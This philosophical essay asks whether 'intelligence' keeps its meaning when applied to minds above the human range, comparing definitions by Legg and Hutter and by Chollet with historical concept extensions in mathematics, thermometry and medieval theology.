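# Extending the concept of intelligence to minds beyond the human range

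## What does "intelligence" mean, and why is it hard to apply beyond humans?

In everyday use, intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. People apply the word to adults, children and animals, such as a dog that works out how to lift a latch. Psychologists have tried to measure intelligence since at least 1905, when Alfred Binet gave French children thirty short tasks such as counting coins and comparing weights. Computer scientists have tried to build it since the 1950s. Philosophers and AI researchers now also apply the word to hypothetical minds that would surpass the most capable human by as much as that human surpasses a mouse.

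That last use is troublesome because everybody who knows the word "intelligence" learned it from cases at or below the human level. The clear examples run from animals such as dogs and apes to the top of the human range, the span of ability from the least to the most able human. Computer programs already outdo every person at some tasks, but people still argue over whether a given program's success is intelligence at all, so it cannot be the kind of clear example from which a child learns a word. When someone says that a future machine might be far more intelligent than any human, it is fair to ask what they mean. They may be claiming something definite about the machine, or they may be using a familiar word that has little meaning in this case.

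### Concepts with open edges

To have a concept is to be able to use a word properly, which means sorting cases under it and knowing what follows when it applies. Philosophers call the concept's content, roughly the condition a thing must meet, its intension, and the set of things that meet it its extension. Neptune was a planet before anybody saw it, so when astronomers found it in 1846, they learned of one more member of the extension of "planet" and the intension stayed the same. In 2006 astronomers changed the intension, which removed Pluto from the extension although Pluto itself had not changed.

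Calling a new sort of mind intelligent could resemble either episode. Extending a concept means applying it to a new range of cases under stated conditions, which differs from giving an old word a new meaning. A concept's core content is whatever must stay true of it in the new range for it to count as the same concept.

Some concepts come with a rule that decides every new case. The rule for the natural numbers (start somewhere, keep adding one) covers even numbers that nobody will ever write down. In *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, Ogleznev (2023) cites the philosopher Peter Ingram's test that a concept is closed only if someone can state the necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it. Most concepts of things in the world fail this test and are therefore open-ended. Their meaning is definite enough for daily use but leaves open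 whether they apply to cases unlike any from which people learned them.

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher from the Vienna Circle, gave the classic account in a 1945 paper attacking the view that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking it. There he introduced what he called the porosity of concepts, which became "open texture" in English. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a word as having open texture if there could be an object such that neither the established use of the word nor any fact about the object settles whether the word applies to it. Waismann's first example was a cat next door that later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Speakers have never had to decide whether such an animal would still be a cat, an extraordinary cat, or something new.

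The word "gold" shows how open texture differs from ambiguity and vagueness. It is ambiguous because it names both a metal and a colour, and a speaker can clear that up by saying which she means. As a colour word it is vague because gold shades into yellow with no sharp line, though a printer who needs a line can draw one on a chart. As the name of a metal, the word has a steady usage and chemists have tests for it, but it still has open texture. Waismann asks what people would say of a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, yet gave off a new kind of radiation. The existing rules for using the word don't settle whether this substance is gold, even though the word has only one sense here and the substance is not a borderline case between gold and something else. Chemists could add a rule for this substance, but they could not add rules in advance for every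 other surprise, which is why Waismann held that more accurate rules can cure vagueness but not open texture.

Many philosophers would call gold a bad example. On a view that goes back to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, and scientists discover what that nature is. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, so the radiating substance either has that number or doesn't. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view, but they point out that people also classify things for purposes other than science. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. If the view were true of intelligence, researchers could identify the one nature that all known intelligent creatures share and then look for it in less familiar minds. But nobody has found such a nature, and Waismann himself, in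 a 1950 paper, listed intelligence with truth, time and purpose among the concepts that defeat attempts at explicit definition.

A closer model is "mother", an example from Simon Blackburn that Shapiro and Roberts discuss. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg, the woman who carried the foetus and (adoption aside) the woman who reared the child were assumed to be the same person, and they were. Once reproductive medicine separated these roles, it became pointless to ask which woman was the real mother, because speakers had never used the word to choose between them. Intelligence looks similar. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, so a single word can cover all the abilities involved. Machines can have some of these abilities without the rest. As Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence*, feats of memory and calculation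 once counted as hallmarks of human intelligence, and any computer now performs them easily. Speakers who meet such a case can decide it one way or the other, let the word develop two uses, or coin new terms, as they did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Anyone discussing minds above the human range has the same options, but only the first extends the concept, and only if the decision rests on reasons drawn from the old use.

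*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* includes the criticism that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge, and that he wrongly assumed people draw the boundaries of a concept only by defining it. The first criticism is important for higher minds. Suppose astronomers receive a signal and cannot tell whether its source is intelligent. They may know too little about the source, in which case more evidence would settle the question. Or they may know everything they want to know about it and still find that their use of the word "intelligent" does not determine an answer. Only the second case is open texture, and resolving it requires a decision about the concept.

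### Two working definitions

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would cover humans, dogs, flies and robots. They collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for common features. All of the definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most involve success or adjustment, which implies a goal. The emphasis on learning implies that the individual does not fully know its surroundings beforehand. From these features, Legg and Hutter derived the working definition that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives information from them. They then express this definition as a formula.

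Legg and Hutter's definition is a good candidate for extension because it does not require any particular set of capacities. A well-known statement by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning as parts of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, so a mind that reached its goals through capacities humans lack would still qualify. An IQ score cannot be extended in this way, because it measures where a person stands relative to a group of other people. In the original version, the tester divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. This method cannot score a mind beyond all humans, because there is no age at which normal humans perform like one.

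In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by achievement. He argues that a designer can give a system skill at almost any task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. For example, a lookup table that matches each situation it meets to the nearest one stored can play a video game superbly if it stores enough situations, but it can hardly cope with anything new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

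His explanation of why people overlook this also shows why the word is hard to extend beyond humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability that is useful for much else. Among humans, strong chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without any such general ability. Inferring intelligence from a feat works for humans because of how they learn, and it does not automatically work for anything else.

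In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency in learning, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That seems about right. Chollet's definition is also closer to Legg and Hutter's than it looks, since Legg and Hutter remark that dealing with a hard problem immediately may only show experience, and that intelligence seems to lie in adapting as fast as the problem allows.

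The deeper disagreement is over whether to measure intelligence relative to humans. Legg and Hutter want an absolute measure and warn against an anthropocentric one, while Chollet holds that a human frame of reference is "necessary". He compares general intelligence with physical fitness. People who are good at running also tend to be good at swimming and climbing, yet no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. He argues that human thought is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Intelligence tests don't reveal this narrowness because their designers include only tasks that humans can do.

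Chollet's argument establishes that any measurement of intelligence needs a stated scope of tasks. It gives weaker support to the claim that the scope must be human, because he says that human-relevant tasks are the only ones people can meaningfully assess "at this time". This is a limit on assessment, and the concept itself may extend further. Chollet sees no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and he allows for systems that learn better than humans within the human scope, or that cover a broader one. Extending the concept to better learners is much easier, since the tasks stay familiar and only the level rises. A broader scope may include tasks that no human understands. Chollet adds that people would not even perceive a system as intelligent if its scope had no overlap with their own.

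### Minds defined by comparison

The standard definitions of a more-than-human mind avoid these difficulties by specifying very little. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the now usual definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Because Bostrom requires only "virtually all", a mind that was no better than humans in a single domain would meet his definition but not Good's.

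Both definitions require only that the mind surpass ours. They are like the description "a number greater than a million", which is clear but tells you almost nothing about which number it is. Neither definition explains how such a mind would work, or specifies how far it would surpass ours beyond the words "far" and "greatly". Good counts the intellectual activities of humans, and Bostrom's "domains of interest" are presumably domains that already interest somebody, so neither definition would count abilities in a field that no human has conceived of.

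A thin concept of intelligence is enough for some purposes. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's book, reports the philosopher David Chalmers's point that arguments for runaway growth in machine ability can succeed even if "intelligence" is a confused grab-bag of capabilities, as long as better technology keeps raising some of the important ones. The point is sound, and it lets someone argue that there will be minds above the human range without first settling what "intelligence" means. But it does not help with saying what is true of those minds once they exist, which requires a more definite concept.

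Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, use "open-ended intelligence" for the gradual self-organisation through which agents come to exist as distinct things with boundaries and goals. The term could be confused with "open-ended concept", where "open-ended" describes a meaning rather than a process. They object that Legg and Hutter's definition presupposes an agent already separate from its environment and already equipped with aims, and they hold that general intelligence begins earlier, with the formation of the problems that an agent will later solve. Their idea looks more like a new subject under the old word than the extension of the concept of intelligence they present it as, since a process that produces agents is not an ability that one agent has more of than another. Their objection about goals still applies to intelligence as an ability, because anyone who rates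 a mind by its success needs some idea of what it is trying to do, and this may be hard to discover for a mind far above the human range.

### How an extension can fail

The word "intelligence" can become empty if someone removes so many conditions that it no longer rules anything out. Legg and Hutter give an example from the study of animals, where bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success meant number of offspring. Defining intelligence as "whatever a higher mind has more of" has the same problem, because it lets someone call any powerful thing intelligent, even a hurricane, without telling us anything about it.

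A change of meaning is harder to notice, because the new use may be clear in itself. When the meaning has changed, familiar conclusions no longer follow. If we call a person intelligent, others expect that she can use new information and will cope with some problems she has not seen before. If a writer calls a higher mind intelligent and none of those expectations applies, the writer is using the word in a different sense.

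The remaining danger is assuming that other minds have human traits. People tend to imagine a very intelligent being as a very intelligent person, with a person's curiosity, pride or ambition, and to expect that talent at one thing signals talent at others, as it does in humans. The same habit leads them to miss intelligence that does not look human. Chollet remarks that people credit other creatures with intelligence only reluctantly, when they show human-like behaviour such as language or tool use, and do not see it in an octopus's camouflage, even though that is complex and adaptable. This bias can also affect experiments. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a tester who tests them by sight will underrate them.

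The obvious way to avoid either of these dangers risks the other. Removing conditions from the concept gets rid of smuggled traits, but if we remove enough of them, even bacteria count as intelligent. We can add conditions back to keep the concept from becoming empty, but we can only take them from the human range and the animals below it, so we may smuggle in the same traits again.

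## How have other concepts been extended beyond the cases they were learned from?

Extending the concept of intelligence means choosing which of its conditions to keep. Mathematicians and physicists faced this choice with other concepts long enough ago that we can judge the results. They defined powers that can't be calculated by repeated multiplication, compared the sizes of infinite collections, and assigned temperatures to kilns too hot for any thermometer.

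### Exponents

Schoolchildren learn that a^n means n copies of a multiplied together, so 2^3 is 2 · 2 · 2, or 8. That explanation gives no meaning to 2^0, or to 2^(1/2), which would require half a copy of 2. But three copies of a times two more copies make five copies, and in general a^m · a^n = a^(m+n). Mathematicians extended exponents by requiring the new ones to obey this law too.

For an exponent of zero, the law gives a^0 · a^n = a^(0+n) = a^n. Multiplying by a^0 therefore changes nothing, so a^0 must be 1 as long as a is not zero. For negative exponents, the law gives a^(−n) · a^n = a^0 = 1, so a^(−n) = 1/a^n.

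For an exponent of one half, the law gives a^(1/2) · a^(1/2) = a^1 = a, so a^(1/2) is a number whose square is a. If a is positive, there are two such numbers, one positive and one negative. If we also allow quarters as exponents, the law gives a^(1/4) · a^(1/4) = a^(1/2), so a^(1/2) is the square of a real number and can't be negative. Therefore a^(1/2) is the positive root, √a.

Mathematicians had to give something up to get these results. Every power of 2 that a child has met is even, but 2^0 is 1, which is odd. The law of exponents was also true of all the old cases, and it was the better one to keep because it holds for every base and people rely on it whenever they calculate with powers. Evenness holds only for even bases, and few calculations need it. Any extension has to give up some things that were true of every old case, because otherwise its new cases would just be more of the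 old ones.

The law doesn't determine 0^0, because it only requires that 0^0 · 0^0 = 0^0, and both 0 and 1 satisfy that. It also doesn't determine 2^√2, because √2 is not a fraction, so multiplying 2^√2 by itself never gives a whole-number power of 2. Mathematicians can determine 2^√2 by adding another fact about the old cases, that a larger exponent gives a larger power of 2. Then 2^√2 must lie between 2^1.41 and 2^1.42, which are about 2.657 and 2.676, and closer fractions narrow the range to a single value near 2.665.

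Negative bases cause a worse problem. Whole-number exponents also obey the law a^n · b^n = (a · b)^n. If we introduce a new number, (−1)^(1/2), and multiply it by itself, adding the exponents gives (−1)^1, which is −1, but multiplying the bases gives 1^(1/2), which is 1. Although the two laws never conflict for whole-number exponents, anyone who wants square roots of negative numbers has to restrict one of them.

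### Infinite collections

The size of infinite collections raises the same difficulty, and mathematicians disagreed for centuries about which principle to drop. People learn to compare sizes from finite collections, using two principles. The part–whole principle is that a whole is larger than any part of it, so a bag holds fewer apples after somebody takes one out. The matching principle is that two collections are equal in size exactly when their members pair off with none left over, as when every guest has a chair and no chair is empty. For finite collections, the two principles always give the same result.

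In 1638 Galileo gave the classic example of a conflict between the part–whole principle and the matching principle. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are only some of the whole numbers, so by the part–whole principle there are fewer squares than whole numbers. But we can pair every whole number with its square, 1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9 and so on, without leaving out any number or square, so by the matching principle there are equally many.

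Mancosu (2009), in *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*, traces the responses to this puzzle. Galileo concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" apply only to finite quantities. Others kept the principle that a whole is greater than any of its parts. In the ninth century, the mathematician Thabit ibn Qurra held that the even numbers are half of all the numbers. In the nineteenth, Bernard Bolzano knew that the members of an infinite collection can be paired one-to-one with the members of a part of it, but he denied that this makes the two equal in size.

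Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, kept one-to-one matching as the test of equal size and gave up the principle that a whole is always larger than its part. On his theory, the squares, the even numbers and the whole numbers all have the same size, though a part is never larger than the whole. Cantor still felt drawn to the old principle, and wrote that the whole numbers have "more reality" than the even numbers, although the two collections have the same number of members.

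His choice proved useful because matching does not make all infinite collections equal. Cantor proved that no one can pair the real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line, with the whole numbers, so there are more real numbers. But matching also makes arithmetic with infinite sizes uninformative. Bellomo (2016), in *Theories of size for infinite collections*, calls it "flat", since the sum or product of two infinite sizes is the larger of the two.

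The logician Kurt Gödel argued in 1947 that Cantor had hardly any choice in how to extend "number" to infinite collections. Whatever the word means for them, Gödel reasoned, repainting or moving the objects in a collection should not change their number. If the members of two collections pair off exactly, we could in principle alter each member of one until it was just like its partner in the other. The two collections would then be indistinguishable, so they would have the same number of members. Since altering the objects doesn't change their number, the two collections must have had the same number of members from the start.

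Mancosu answers that some consistent theories of infinite size keep the part–whole principle. Fred Katz developed one in a 1981 dissertation at MIT, and from 1995 Vieri Benci and his colleagues developed another, whose sizes they call numerosities. They start by counting how many members of a collection occur up to each whole number. For the even numbers, starting from 0, the running counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. Each count is finite and therefore unproblematic, and the theory uses these counts to compare infinite collections. The running count of the squares soon falls behind that of the even numbers and never catches up, so there are fewer squares.

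The numerosity of a finite collection is its ordinary count, and the usual algebraic laws of addition and multiplication hold for infinite numerosities as well. A simpler way to respect the old intuition would be to measure the share of the whole numbers that a collection takes up in the long run, which is one half for the even numbers and one third for the multiples of three. Mancosu rejects this as a theory of size because every finite collection would get a share of zero, so three apples would be as many as three thousand.

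Theories of numerosity also show where Gödel's argument goes wrong. If we assign the members of an infinite collection to different positions, the running counts change, and the numerosity may change with them. So a defender of numerosities can reject the premise that rearranging objects never changes their number. Everybody accepts that premise for finite collections, but applying it to infinite ones already assumes Cantor's view. Mancosu is right about this, and his reply is stronger because it is backed by worked-out theories rather than the mere possibility of one.

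Numerosities also have a serious drawback, because some comparisons between them depend on an arbitrary choice. At positions 0 to 5, the running counts for the odd numbers are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, while those for the even numbers are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. The two are equal at every odd position, and the even numbers are one ahead at every even position. The theory settles such cases with an ultrafilter, which is roughly a rule for which sets of positions count as decisive. An ultrafilter must include either the odd positions or the even ones, but not both. If it includes the odd positions, there are as many even numbers as odd numbers. If it includes the even positions, there is exactly one more even number than there are odd numbers, and the numerosity of all the whole numbers is odd. The ordinary concept of number gives no reason to prefer either answer. Mathematicians also cannot prove from the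 standard axioms of set theory that an ultrafilter of the required kind exists.

### When an extension is forced

In *The logic of concept expansion*, Buzaglo (2002) argues that a concept can expand and remain the same concept, which logicians have traditionally denied. He tries to describe expansion in logical terms, treating a concept as a function that gives an answer for some cases but not others. For example, "has the same number of members as" gives an answer for any two finite collections but is undefined for infinite ones. An expansion supplies some of the missing answers without changing any of the old ones.

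Many different expansions meet that condition, so Buzaglo adds stronger conditions, which Bellomo sets out. A set of laws forces an expansion if every other expansion that obeys those laws agrees with it wherever both give an answer. For example, the law for adding exponents forces 2^0 = 1, because any expansion that obeys the law and gives 2^0 a value must give it the value 1. A forced expansion is strongly forced if no other set of laws forces an expansion that contradicts it.

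The matching principle forces Cantor's answers about infinite collections. Bellomo argues that the part–whole principle likewise forces the answers of numerosity theory, and that neither expansion is strongly forced because the two sets of answers conflict. The conclusion about Cantor seems right, but the argument overstates what the part–whole principle forces. Whether there are as many odd numbers as even ones, for example, also depends on the choice of ultrafilter.

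Bellomo notes that Gödel describes Cantor's way of extending arithmetic as "again without any arbitrariness", which suggests that Gödel may have meant only that it was the one natural choice, not the only consistent one. On that reading, the ultrafilter supports Gödel's claim. A defender of Cantor could also claim that matching was part of the concept of number from the start, and so was never optional. Bellomo replies that this claim needs an argument, because people learned the concept from finite collections, where the part–whole principle held just as reliably.

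If the old concept does not settle the matter, mathematicians need another reason for choosing. The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggested that Cantor's extension was the rational one because it preserved analogues of the laws of ordinary arithmetic, while Bolzano's approach led nowhere. Mancosu points out that numerosities preserve those laws more fully than Cantor's numbers do. The remaining argument for Cantor's theory is that it reveals a lot about other parts of mathematics. Mathematicians can use it to prove, for instance, that the solutions of polynomial equations with rational coefficients can be paired with the whole numbers. The real numbers cannot be paired with the whole numbers, so nearly all of them are not solutions of any such equation, although such numbers had seemed rare. That is a good reason to use Cantor's concept, but nobody could have found it by studying how people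 count everyday objects.

### Temperatures beyond the reach of mercury

Mathematicians can choose a law and work out its consequences, but people who extend a physical concept can also get the facts wrong. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to know how hot his kilns were. According to the V&A, mercury thermometers could not measure above 356 °C (673 °F), while kilns reached around 1,000 °C, so potters relied on skilled workers' judgement, with uneven results.

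Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks when it is hot enough, and seems to shrink more the hotter it gets. In 1782 he used this to make a pyrometer, an instrument for measuring very high temperatures. As the Royal Society (2023) describes it, he moulded small pieces of clay to fit the widest part of a tapering gap in a brass gauge, which was marked zero on a scale. Firing shrank a piece so that it slid further along the gap, and the scale showed how far. Clay begins to shrink at about red heat, so zero stood for red heat.

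The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes what happened next in a 2004 book, summarised in NYU's lecture slides *Inventing Temperature*. Wedgwood's scale began well above the point where mercury thermometers failed, so the two scales had no temperature in common, and people wanted to know what his degrees meant in Fahrenheit. Wedgwood connected the scales with a piece of silver, which expands as it gets hotter. He compared the silver with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones, and concluded that red heat was about 1,077 °F and that each degree on his gauge equalled 130 °F. Cast iron melted at 130 on the gauge, so its melting point came out at 1,077 + 130 · 130 = 17,977 °F.

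The modern figure is about 2,100 to 2,190 °F. Even a revised conversion, with smaller degrees, gave 8,696 °F.

The conversion relied on clay shrinking by the same amount for each equal rise in temperature, and modern melting points show that it doesn't. Silver, which we now know melts at about 1,763 °F, melted at 28 on Wedgwood's gauge. If we accept his figure for red heat, each of the first 28 degrees was worth about 25 °F on average, while each degree between the melting points of silver and cast iron was worth only about 4 °F. No single conversion factor could have been right, and Wedgwood's 130 °F per degree was far too high throughout. The gauge also placed copper's melting point, at 27, just below silver's, although copper melts at a temperature more than 200 °F higher. Other people had difficulty reproducing Wedgwood's clay pieces, so they could not reliably repeat his measurements.

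The chemist John Frederic Daniell could tell, without a perfect thermometer, that silver did not need to get thousands of degrees hotter to melt after reaching a bright red heat. He wrote that anybody who worked with silver crucibles knew that it melts very soon after that point. The small amount of extra fuel and air needed to melt it could not account for such a large rise in temperature.

Wedgwood's critics proposed other ways to measure high temperatures, but each was also open to doubt. Some critics measured how much ice a hot object melted, which assumed that the object gives off the same amount of heat for each degree it cools. Others timed how long an object took to cool, which depended on an uncertain law of cooling. Others measured the expansion of a platinum bar or of air in a metal vessel, without proof that platinum or air expands evenly at such temperatures. For the melting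 point of cast iron, the methods gave figures between about 1,600 and 3,500 °F. These figures varied widely but were much closer to one another than to Wedgwood's. Chang concludes that the main strength of these rival standards "was in their agreement with each other". Scientists dropped Wedgwood's clay scale and used the other methods to correct and extend one another.

The agreement between the platinum and ice scales was evidence for both, although the reasoning may look circular because each scale was trusted because it agreed with the other. Chang accepts that there was no secure foundation, and borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea because they can never bring it into dry dock. But a mistaken assumption about melting ice would not normally produce the same error as a mistaken assumption about platinum, so if both methods were badly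 wrong, they would probably disagree. The argument is much weaker when the methods share an assumption, because a single mistake could then produce the same error in all of them.

The history of very low temperatures shows the risk of relying on one instrument. When Johann Gmelin travelled through Siberia between 1733 and 1743, his mercury thermometer fell to −120 °F. The mercury had frozen, so the reading no longer gave the air temperature, but Gmelin trusted it because he believed that a thermometer, unlike the human senses, could not mislead him. In 1781–82 Thomas Hutchins, working at Fort Albany in Canada, put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and found that the mercury around it froze at about −40 °F. Claude Pouillet confirmed this in 1837 with a thermocouple, which measures temperature through the electric current produced where two metals meet. It gave −40.5 °C (−40.9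 °F), and six alcohol thermometers all agreed with it to within half a degree Celsius.

### Does a new way of measuring make a new concept?

So far this account has assumed that Wedgwood and the makers of mercury thermometers were trying to measure the same thing. The American physicist Percy Bridgman questioned assumptions of this kind. At Harvard he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and existing gauges broke down, so he had to devise new ones. In 1927 he concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). By operations he meant chiefly the steps by which someone measures a thing.

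Length was Bridgman's main example. We can measure a football pitch with a ruler or tape, but astronomers have to use light and a good deal of calculation to measure the distance to a star. Bridgman held that lengths measured in these two ways are strictly two concepts and ought to have two names. If both methods give the same result wherever both are possible, people may use one word for convenience, but the agreement does not prove that the word stands for one thing. He also warned that nothing in language or mathematics shows where to stop extending a concept. Because numbers continue for ever, it is easy to assume that a quantity we measure with them does too.

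On Bridgman's original view, Wedgwood had invented a new concept, clay temperature, rather than extended the concept of temperature. The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that a method of measurement could then never be mistaken. If clay temperature is whatever the clay gauge shows, then copper really does melt at a lower clay temperature than silver, and Daniell had no grounds to object. Carl Hempel added that science would break up into an endless number of concepts, one for each method, whereas it aims to connect different phenomena through simple laws. Bridgman later admitted that equating meaning with operations went "obviously too far" when taken out of context.

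Chang's encyclopedia entry answers Bridgman by pointing out that measurement is only one use of a concept. Long before anyone had a thermometer for kilns, people knew that fire heats whatever it touches, that a hot object cools in cold air, and that when a hot object touches a colder one, their temperatures move closer together. They assumed that more fuel gives more heat. All of this holds in a kiln as it does in a kitchen, and none of it requires measuring a temperature, so a founder can know how to melt iron without knowing its melting point.

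These practices connected ordinary temperature with kiln temperature before anyone could reliably measure kiln temperature. Critics could also use them to check a new instrument, and Daniell relied on them. Chang therefore sets two conditions for a new method of measurement. It should fit whatever meaning the concept already has in the new range, and agree with the old method wherever the two overlap.

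A weaker form of Bridgman's warning still holds. Two methods may agree by accident where their ranges overlap and measure different things elsewhere, so their agreement is only initial evidence that they measure the same thing. Chang still requires anyone who extends a concept to be able to point to something people actually do in the new range that connects it with the old one, but he doesn't require this to be a measurement.

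### A test for extensions

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any proposed extension:

1. Which laws of the old concept does it keep, and which does it give up?
2. Do the laws it keeps determine a single answer in each new case?
3. Where the old and new methods both work, do they agree?
4. Where the old method no longer works, do independent methods agree with one another?

A bad answer does not always mean that the extension has failed. If the laws do not determine a single answer, someone has to choose between extensions, as Cantor did, and should state and justify the choice. Disagreement with the old method where both work is more damaging, because the new method may be measuring something else, as with the long-run share, which treats all finite collections alike. If independent methods disagree, we should distrust the numbers, but the concept may still apply, just as kilns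 had temperatures even when every figure for them was unreliable. The question about independent methods doesn't arise for exponents, since nobody measures 2^0.

The test gives a mixed result for intelligence. Among humans, people who achieve their goals in many different settings also tend to learn new skills quickly. Legg and Hutter's definition extends the first ability beyond humans, and Chollet's extends the second. A machine may have one ability without the other, so the two definitions can rank the same pair of minds in opposite orders, just as the matching and part–whole principles disagree about the squares. The ordinary concept can therefore be extended in more than one way, and anyone who says that a mind is more intelligent than ours should say which ability they mean. The choice matters less for a mind that both achieves more than we do and learns faster, since it ranks above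 us on either definition. We can check for overlap fairly easily, by seeing whether a proposed measure ranks people roughly as existing tests do. Finding independent methods that work above the human range is much harder. A test designed for humans may still produce a score for a far more capable mind, but that score could be misleading, like the reading on Gmelin's thermometer after its mercury had frozen.

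## Does "intellect" keep its meaning when applied to a mind above ours?

Medieval Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers applied the word "intellect" to God and the angels, whose minds they believed to be far above ours. They had learned the word from human beings and could not examine a higher mind to test it, the way Wedgwood's critics could melt another piece of silver to test a temperature scale. So they argued at length about what the word could still mean.

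The possible answers fall under three terms from logic. A word is univocal when it has the same sense applied to two things, as "animal" does when applied to a horse and a dog. It is equivocal when the senses are unrelated, as when "bat" names both a flying mammal and a piece of cricket equipment. It is analogical when the senses differ but are related, as when we call a person healthy and also call a diet healthy because it helps keep people healthy. These differences affect what we can infer. We can infer that horses and dogs need food from the fact that animals do, but we can't infer what the flying mammal eats from facts about cricket bats.

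The sentence "it plans" is a good test of each position. A woman planning a house wants shelter for her family, considers several layouts, rejects one as too expensive, and decides that the builders should lay the foundations before they raise the walls. Her thoughts come in a sequence, and so do the building steps she thinks about. The medieval writers discussed here held that God never changes and has no parts, so God can have no sequence of thoughts. If they were right, does it still make sense to say that God plans?

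### Maimonides: only negations are safe

The Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides gave the most radical answer in his *Guide for the Perplexed*, finished around 1190. He held that when we apply a word such as "wisdom", "power", "will" or "life" to both God and creatures, the two uses have nothing in common but the sound of the word.

Maimonides's main argument starts from the claim that two things are similar only if they belong to the same kind. A mustard seed and the outermost sphere of the heavens are similar in having three dimensions, although one is tiny and the other enormous. If God's wisdom were like ours but much greater, a single definition would cover both, and God would belong to a kind that includes us. Some theologians accepted the single definition but still denied any similarity, and Maimonides accused them of not following their own principle.

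He also argued that we cannot picture God as a being who happens to have a great deal of wisdom. A woman can exist without being wise, so her wisdom is added to what she is. Nothing can be added to God in this way, because in God even existence is identical with essence.

Maimonides illustrates the point with a story from the Talmud about a king who owned millions of gold coins and whose subjects praised him for owning silver. He notes that the subjects named the wrong metal. If they had instead understated the number of gold coins, the story would have implied that God has more of what we have. Maimonides thinks we make the same mistake as the subjects whenever we describe God by enlarging a human excellence.

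He still allows two ways of speaking. The first is to describe what God does, using the words we would use of a person who did the same things. For example, God gives embryos what they need to survive. A person who did that would be acting out of mercy, so we call God merciful, without claiming that God feels anything. Many such descriptions can apply to a single cause. Fire can bleach, blacken, melt, harden, boil and burn things, and somebody who didn't understand fire might suppose that it contained six different powers.

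The other way is to say what God is not, so that "God is wise" means that God is not ignorant. Maimonides explains the claim that God has a will as a denial that God acts hastily or neglects what he has made, and he adds that created things show order and intention. On this reading, "God plans" means that the world is well arranged and that its cause is not careless. It doesn't imply a process of thinking, so it can be true even if God does not think in a sequence of steps.

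To show that negations can tell us something, Maimonides gives the example of people who know the word "ship" but not what a ship is. One learns that a ship is not a mineral, another that it is not a plant, others that it is not flat, not a sphere and not solid, until the last of them has nearly the right idea. The method works well for ships because the learners already know the main kinds of physical object, and each denial rules some out. But Maimonides also says that God belongs to no kind at all, so denials about God can't narrow the possibilities in this way.

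Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who taught at Oxford and Paris, raised a related objection about a century later, in a text translated in his *Philosophical Writings*. He pointed out that "not a stone" is true of God, but also of a chimera and of nothing at all. If we attach the negation to some subject, we need a positive idea of that subject, and if that idea is negative too, the same question comes up again. The objection is strong, because "not hasty" is also true of a wall, so it suggests a planner only to someone who already thinks the thing can plan.

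Maimonides would answer that a false idea of what something is does more damage than an empty one. If you believed someone who told you that an elephant has one leg and three wings and lives at the bottom of the sea, you would be thinking of something that doesn't exist, rather than of an elephant with a few details wrong.

### Aquinas: the perfection and our way of naming it

The theologian Thomas Aquinas replied to Maimonides in the 1260s in *The names of God*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*. He objects that Maimonides cannot explain why we choose some words for God and avoid others. If "God lives" means only that God is unlike a lifeless thing, then we could equally say "God is a body" and mean that God is not mere unformed matter. He makes the same objection to the view that "God is good" means that God causes good things, since God also causes bodies. He adds that people who call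 God living mean more than either theory allows.

Aquinas distinguishes the perfection a word names from the way the word names it. Materiality is part of what "stone" means, so we can call God a stone only in metaphor. "Living" and "good" name perfections without including the limited way in which creatures have them, so the perfections they name belong to God literally, and even more properly than to us. But the way these words name those perfections doesn't fit God, because we formed the words by looking at creatures.

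Aquinas concludes that words like "wise" apply to God and creatures analogically, in related but different senses. They can't be univocal, with the same meaning in both cases, because "wise" said of a man picks out a quality distinct from his essence, power and existence, and nothing in God is distinct in that way. They can't be equivocal, with unrelated meanings, because then the words in any argument from creatures to God would change meaning partway through, and nobody could prove anything about God.

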